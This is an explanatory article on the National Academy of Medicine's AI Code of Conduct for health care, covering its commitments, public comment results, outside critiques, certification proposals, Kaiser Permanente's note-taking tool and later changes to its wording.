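These actions mostly help workers adjust, and none limits how much extra work a hospital may assign. The Academy warns that AI will not bring the expected benefits while the payment system rewards quantity over quality, but its priority actions mention payment models only under the equity commitment.

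### Monitor performance

This commitment requires people to look for problems and share what they find. According to the National Academy of Medicine, developers should disclose where and when they collected their data and which groups the data represent. When an error causes harm during development or early use, staff should be able to investigate its cause without fear of retaliation.

Companies have the least reason to follow the part about sharing. In its advice to researchers, the NAM acknowledges that private firms may withhold findings unless publishing them makes business sense, so it considers public research funding essential. The priority actions are standard measures of quality and safety, and consistent frameworks for applying them.

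Cary and colleagues point out that the code sets no schedule for monitoring and no threshold for action. They suggest reviews after 30 and 90 days and then every quarter. A hospital could adopt that schedule immediately, but it would still have to decide what error rate is too high.

### Innovate and learn

The National Academy of Medicine warns that expensive tools will stay in large, wealthy health systems, so the new phrase "with scalable design" connects innovation to equity. But when a tool spreads easily, its errors do too, which makes monitoring more important.

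Developers should define a "teaming model" that sets out what the user does, what the software does and who is accountable for each part of the task. The National Academy of Medicine's priority actions are a funded national research agenda, incentives to share lessons, and investment in innovation. The agenda would include research on retiring tools.

### Who is supposed to act

Expert working groups turned the commitments into advice for different parts of the health sector. The National Academy of Medicine also names what each group is best placed to contribute:

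- **Developers** bring technical experience to industry standards.
- **Researchers** assess methods and results independently.
- **Health systems and insurers** adapt tools locally, train staff and can use payment to reward good practice.
- **Patients and advocates** report what AI does to their care and what they want from it.
- **Federal agencies** use funding and regulation.
- **Health workers** identify what their work requires and can influence contracts.
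- **Quality and safety experts** act as independent auditors.
- **Ethicists and equity experts** help to weigh competing interests.

The strength of the advice varies by audience. The NAM often writes that developers "should" or "must" act and that health systems "should consider" acting, but says only that federal agencies "could" act. The NAM also tells developers to put the commitments ahead of profit "while still meeting business needs", which offers little help when a company cannot do both.

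The National Academy of Medicine chose what it calls the "vital few" priority actions for their potential to set off further change, and it drew on behavioral economics to make good choices easier and more rewarding. Its summary table lists federal bodies among the responsible parties for at least 13 of the 16 actions. Its guidance also suggests that agencies could include the code in criteria for approving products or in the conditions for participating in Medicare and Medicaid, which would make parts of a voluntary code compulsory for many companies and hospitals.

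### The crosswalk between the two lists

The National Academy of Medicine links the ten principles to the six commitments in a crosswalk table, where green shading marks the cells in which a principle and a commitment align. The accompanying text explains only one of the 60 cells, the link between "secure" and "advance humanity". Protecting data serves both aims of the commitment because a data breach can damage patients' mental well-being, which is part of health, and their trust, which is part of human connection.

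This reasoning is sound but very broad. Almost any failure of health AI could harm someone's health or trust, so the same argument would link nearly every principle to "advance humanity". A hospital would learn more by writing its own reason in each cell than by copying the shading. The crosswalk also still has "Draft" in its title and mixes old and new wording. It keeps the older "human connection" and omits the newer "scalable design", but it uses the newer "practice" instead of "clinical practice".

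### An example: screening for diabetic eye disease

The National Academy of Medicine (NAM) describes IDx-DR as the first autonomous medical AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration approved. The program checks photographs for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. It is autonomous because it gives a diagnosis itself instead of advising a clinician, so a primary care practice can use it without an eye specialist. The NAM cites promising evidence that such tools lead more people to be screened, but warns that users may not notice when a tool's performance changes or know where it works poorly.

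The National Academy of Medicine (NAM) does not apply every commitment to the program. The table below illustrates how an imaginary rural clinic might do so, using the NAM's five stages of the AI lifecycle.

| Stage | What the stage involves | Illustration: the clinic's decisions | Main commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Set goals, identify the people involved and choose measures of success | Patients and staff choose timely treatment as the goal, and count how many people with the disease reach a specialist | Advance humanity; engage impacted individuals |
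| Data management | Obtain, protect and check data | The clinic asks whether the developer's images include patients and cameras like its own | Ensure equity |
| Development | Build or buy a system, adapt it and test it | The clinic buys a tool and compares its results with specialists' readings, group by group | Ensure equity; monitor performance |
| Implementation | Try the system in a test setting, then fit it into daily work | Nurses help decide who takes the photographs and explains the results, and get time for both | Improve workforce well-being; engage impacted individuals |
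| Maintenance | Monitor results, correct problems and retire the system if necessary | The clinic tracks missed cases, shares its findings and stops using the tool if errors pass a set limit | Monitor performance; innovate and learn |

The goal chosen at the design stage affects every later stage. If the clinic counted only completed screenings, the tool could look successful while patients with the disease waited months for treatment. The first commitment makes health the aim, so the clinic also has to track whether patients receive care.

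An autonomous tool is also a hard case for the position that AI should support human decisions until the evidence is adequate. More screening is a benefit, but it does not show that the tool's diagnoses are as good as a specialist's. The National Academy of Medicine notes that a growing number of studies examine how well these tools work, but it does not report the results or apply its own test to the tools.

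The test also leaves out a comparison that matters in a rural clinic, where the alternative to AI may be no examination. Suppose 100 of the clinic's patients have the disease. If 40 travel to a specialist who detects 95% of cases, the specialist finds 38. If 90 accept a photograph at the clinic and the tool detects 90% of cases, the tool finds 81. These figures are invented, but they show how a less accurate tool could still find more disease than a specialist.

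The clinic would still need to consider the other commitments. The tool would miss nine of the 90 patients it examined, and if most of those nine belonged to one ethnic group, the clinic would have an equity problem despite the higher total. Some patients might also skip a later examination because of a clear result. The clinic could respond by sending patients in the affected group to a specialist, helping with their travel, and using the tool for everyone else while the developer worked on the fault.

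Suppose the developer then released a corrected version. In the case of IDx-DR, the NAM prefers accountability over adaptability, which would favor testing the update on the clinic's own images before using it, even though patients would wait longer for the improvement. If the clinic later retired the tool, it would need another way to examine the patients who relied on it.

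## Public comment, use and later changes, 2024–2026

The National Academy of Medicine (NAM) took comments on the draft code for just under twelve weeks, until 30 June 2024. Individuals could fill in an online survey, and NAM staff heard reactions at presentations that federal agencies, industry coalitions and professional associations had requested. The results appear in the NAM's *AI Code of Conduct Framework* (2025), a chapter of the final publication.

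### The survey and its results

Respondents included clinicians, researchers, patients and their families, AI developers, manufacturers, ethicists, standards bodies, health systems and federal agencies. Insurers are not on the Academy's list of respondents, although the final publication has advice for them.

Survey respondents judged whether the Code Principles and Code Commitments were clear, relevant, complete, concise, robust and adaptable. They answered "yes", "somewhat" or "no" and could add comments. The National Academy of Medicine reports that the "vast majority" found both lists relevant, clear and concise. A smaller majority found them complete, robust and adaptable. Only about half thought the lists were sufficient to focus attention and action on the issues that must be addressed for health AI to benefit people.

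The Academy doesn't report the number of respondents or any percentages. It also doesn't explain how it counted answers of "somewhat" on the three-point scale. If 30 people in 100 answered yes, 40 somewhat and 30 no, the share in favor could be 30% or 70%, depending on whether "somewhat" counts as support. Readers also can't tell whether hospitals and software companies answered differently.

Respondents found the lists easy to read, but about half were not convinced that the lists would direct attention to the right problems. This was the weakest result, and the most useful, because it concerns the code's purpose. The Academy replied that it had expected this. Adams and colleagues had presented the draft as a "starting point", and working groups were to add detail in a second phase.

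The working groups added detailed advice that fills much of the 2025 publication. This is a reasonable response to people who thought the draft lacked detail. But the lists of Code Principles and Code Commitments barely changed, and the Academy does not report asking anyone whether the added advice made the code sufficient.

### Outside responses

Sage Bionetworks, a nonprofit research organization, sent the NAM detailed comments, which Novakowski, Doerr and colleagues (2024) summarized in a blog post on 19 June. They assessed all 16 items against the survey's six criteria. They praised the principles as relevant, brief and adaptable, but thought many, if not most, needed to be more robust and complete.

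Most of their objections were that the draft did not specify who would do something or who would judge it. The table pairs the main objections with what the NAM later published.

| Question about the draft | Answer in the 2025 publication |
|---|---|
| Who decides whether a use of AI puts health and human connection first? | No named judge, but proposals for standards, certification and local governance bodies |
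| Who judges the "proof of appropriate steps" toward fairness? | Same definition, plus a proposal for standard measures of bias |
| Who has to be able to understand the information about an AI system? | Same definition, plus advice to make performance measures clear to the public, patients and caregivers |
| Who is liable for harm? | The added word "controls", and a suggestion that buyers could shift some liability by contract |
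| Who monitors AI, and where do the results appear? | Same rule, plus advice to developers and health systems, and a proposal for public information like that on ClinicalTrials.gov, the federal register of clinical trials |
| Who defines "moral well-being", and how would anyone measure it? | Same phrase, plus a call for research and measurement |

A short definition cannot answer all of these questions, since no single phrase could name the right decision maker for a software company, a rural clinic and a federal agency. Liability is different, because a patient harmed by an AI tool needs to know whom to hold responsible. Novakowski and colleagues asked whether everyone would have to wait for the courts to decide. They proposed that the code set out a clear chain of funding, ownership and liability, but the final text does not include one.

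They also objected to judging fairness or the common good by a "reasonable person" standard, the legal test of what an ordinary careful person would do, because what seems reasonable to most people can include existing bias. Under "accessible", they warned that AI models built from sensitive health data can threaten the privacy of individuals and groups, and suggested "gated" models, which only approved users could access. None of these comments changed the three definitions, and the new wording of "efficient" lacks the criteria that the Sage commenters wanted for weighing savings against health.

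Payne, Johnson and colleagues (2025) wrote *Toward an artificial intelligence code of conduct for health and healthcare*, a paper in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*, as members of the code's steering committee and of the NAM group that started the project. They ask specialists in biomedical informatics, the study of how to use data and computing in health, to help refine and apply the code.

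Five of the eight had presented a similar appeal at the June 2024 conference. Adams and colleagues asked informatics specialists to publicize failures of clinical AI as well as successes, agree on one framework for evaluating it, use standard reporting guidelines for studies, and press regulators to use the results. These are sensible requests, and publicizing failures would give hospitals information that vendors have little reason to publish. But the paper is very weak evidence of how the field received the code.

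Cary and colleagues, none of whom sat on the 2024 steering committee, are generally favorable to the code. Besides their point about nurses, they object that it doesn't specify who has the right to decide, so each hospital has to work out who may approve a tool, who may stop it and what records to keep. They recommend setting up a governance committee before choosing or piloting any AI tool, with a written charter, a register of the models in use, risk levels and a formal check before each new stage. They admit that few studies have measured how much it helps to involve nurses in design.

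The NAM answers this kind of objection by saying that local bodies should make such decisions. The code therefore contains no organization chart, but a small hospital still has to produce one. Neither Cary and colleagues nor the Sage commenters objected to technology companies' role in writing the code.

### Certification without wholesale adoption

The National Academy of Medicine's *The Components Required to Advance Responsible AI* (2025) argues against adopting the code wholesale. People support what they help create, so a hospital that copied both lists without working out its own values would be less committed to them. Organizations that write their own rules could also point out gaps in the code, which would help the Academy improve it.

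The National Academy of Medicine's *Advancing the AI Code of Conduct Framework* (2025) lists certification to the Code Commitments among its priority actions, with independent evaluation and public reporting of certification status. The Academy assigns this to federal agencies, including the Food and Drug Administration and the National Institutes of Health. Certification requires a fixed standard, but each organization that adapts the code ends up with a slightly different version.

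The NAM does not discuss this tension directly, but its model of how change spreads offers an answer. The model, called Tight-Loose-Tight, comes from work by Caldwell and colleagues in 2005 and has three phases:

1. In the first "tight" phase, policy makers, technology firms, health leaders and advocacy groups agree on values, goals and standards. The code belongs here.
2. In the "loose" phase, hospitals and companies find their own ways to meet the goals, testing and adapting as they go.
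3. In the second "tight" phase, they report their results on common measures. Certification belongs here, and the results feed back into the shared goals.

Suppose the shared goal is that AI should write equally accurate notes for patients who speak different languages. One hospital might buy a tool trained on many languages, while another might have interpreters check the notes. If both published their error rates for each language, a certifier could compare the results without requiring either method.

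In principle this removes the conflict, since an organization can write its own rules and still earn a certificate. But it works only if the certificate depends on results that everyone measures the same way. The National Academy of Medicine concedes that no single measure suits every kind of health AI, and that hospitals have no national standards for judging their overall AI governance.

Some commitments would also be much harder to certify than an error rate. To test whether a hospital treats patients "as partners with agency", a certifier would probably need a checklist of items such as how many patients sit on the AI committee and whether they can vote. Hospitals that wanted the certificate would adopt the checklist, which is close to the wholesale adoption the NAM hoped to avoid.

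It is also unclear what the certificate would cover. The Academy draws its lessons from the federal certification of electronic health records, which tested products. It advises certifiers to:

- test products in realistic settings and on realistic data
- deal with the conflict of interest that arises when developers pay the certifier
- require public evidence instead of accepting a developer's word
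- certify products again at intervals, and keep checking them after sale.

This is good advice for judging software, but a certificate for hospitals would need different tests. A product test cannot establish whether a hospital consulted its patients or gave nurses time to learn the system, and the same tool could be part of good practice in one hospital and bad practice in another.

Tight-Loose-Tight shows how certification and local freedom could coexist, but it does not yet show how they could do so under the six commitments as written. A certificate limited to things with agreed measures would be easier to defend. Nobody appears to have launched a certification to the Code Commitments by December 2026.

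### Kaiser Permanente's note-taking tool

The most specific public example of the commitments in a working hospital system comes from Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system and insurer. Its chief medical officer, Andrew Bindman, described it at a webinar on 12 June 2025, covered in Healthcare Innovation's *AI Code of Conduct Addresses Patient Engagement, Performance Monitoring* (2025). Bindman also helped write the code and served on its steering committee.

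The AI tool writes clinical notes while a doctor talks with a patient. Clinicians reported that it performed inconsistently when the conversation was not in English. Kaiser Permanente ran special tests, found problems and paused the tool's use for those conversations. The vendor then corrected the faults. Kaiser Permanente requires patients' consent to use the tool. Bindman said that patients liked having the doctor's attention, and that clinicians spent less time on administrative work and felt less burned out.

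Attention to the patient fits "advance humanity", the pause fits "ensure equity", and the reduction in paperwork fits "improve workforce well-being". But Bindman said that Kaiser Permanente's quality process aligned with the commitments "upon reflection", and that the organization had been using its own framework for responsible AI. This suggests that Kaiser Permanente had already made its decisions when they were matched to the code.

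A hospital using the code to guide a decision might read "ensure equity" before launching a tool, test the tool in each language its patients speak, and delay the launch for some languages. At Kaiser Permanente, by Bindman's account, clinicians who were already using the tool gave the warning. Their feedback worked, and the pause was the right response, but nothing in the account suggests that the code prompted either.

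Bindman presented consent and the assessment of patients' experience as ways to engage the people affected, but a patient who can only accept or refuse a finished tool has little of the influence the commitment calls for. The published account has no figures for errors, burnout or patients' experience, so outsiders cannot judge how well the tool met the other commitments.

The example shows that an organization with a good quality process may already follow much of the code. The code would probably be more useful to a hospital without such a process, but that hospital would have more trouble carrying it out. Bindman said that health systems still needed agreement on how best to monitor AI, both at first and over time. He added that inconsistent standards from governments and certifying bodies would be hardest on organizations with few resources.

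### Adaptation and revision since 2025

The publication's final chapter, the National Academy of Medicine's *Conclusion* (2025), lists next steps that include guides for particular parts of the health sector and tests of the code on important uses of AI. Outside writers have begun producing such guides. The roadmap by Cary and colleagues is for health system leaders. A trade article, Becker's Behavioral Health's *National Academy of Medicine's AI code*, draws on a report of 24 February 2026 and lists seven suggestions for leaders in mental health and addiction care.

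Some of the seven are more concrete than the code. For example, a clinic should find out where it already uses AI, rewrite its consent forms to describe that use, and ask vendors for evidence of clinical validation and bias testing before it connects a tool to patient care.

Another suggestion from Becker's Behavioral Health, that AI should support clinical judgment and not replace it, is stricter than the code. The NAM would allow AI to act more independently in a particular use once the evidence was adequate. The stricter rule may suit addiction treatment, where a mistake can be dangerous and trust is fragile. It also shows that a summary for one field can change the content of the code in ways that people who read only the summary would not notice.

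Both guides are advice, so neither is evidence that a hospital has used the code to choose, change or reject an AI tool. The NAM said from the beginning that it would need to review and revise the code as experience and technology required, but it set no date. No revised edition appears to have followed by December 2026.

### "Equitable" and "fair"

The National Academy of Medicine (NAM) has changed the list of Shared Commitments from which the Code Principles took their names. In May 2025, when the final code came out, the NAM still listed "equitable" and defined it as advancing "parity in individual opportunity to reach full health potential". Its Learning Health System page now gives the same definition for "fair".

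The change came after May 2025. The page refers to a webinar of 17 November 2025 as a past event, so its present version is later than that. "Fair" also appears in the announcement of a national initiative to promote the Shared Commitments. The announcement is undated, but it describes the current year as the twentieth anniversary of the Learning Health System program, which began in 2006, so it dates from 2026. The National Academy of Medicine gives no reason for the new word in either place.

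The NAM's Learning Health System page still defines such a system as one aligned for "continuous improvement, innovation, and equity". The May 2025 brief had "opportunity" in place of "equity", even though its list still included "equitable". Each document uses one of the older terms and one of the newer ones, so it is hard to treat the change as a single decision that the NAM applied throughout.

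The code still has the principle "equitable" and the commitment "ensure equity", but only nine of the ten Code Principles now share a name with a Shared Commitment. The definition of the renamed Shared Commitment stayed the same, so the new name gives hospitals no reason to change their AI rules.

The National Academy of Medicine's 2026 announcement also changes the meaning of "secure". The May 2025 brief defined it as building safeguards into the use of data and AI, but the announcement describes it as sharing protected data and using AI responsibly "to speed progress". The code's definition still requires validated procedures for privacy and security. A hospital that based its AI policy on the announcement could miss that requirement, because the announcement neither includes it nor mentions the code.
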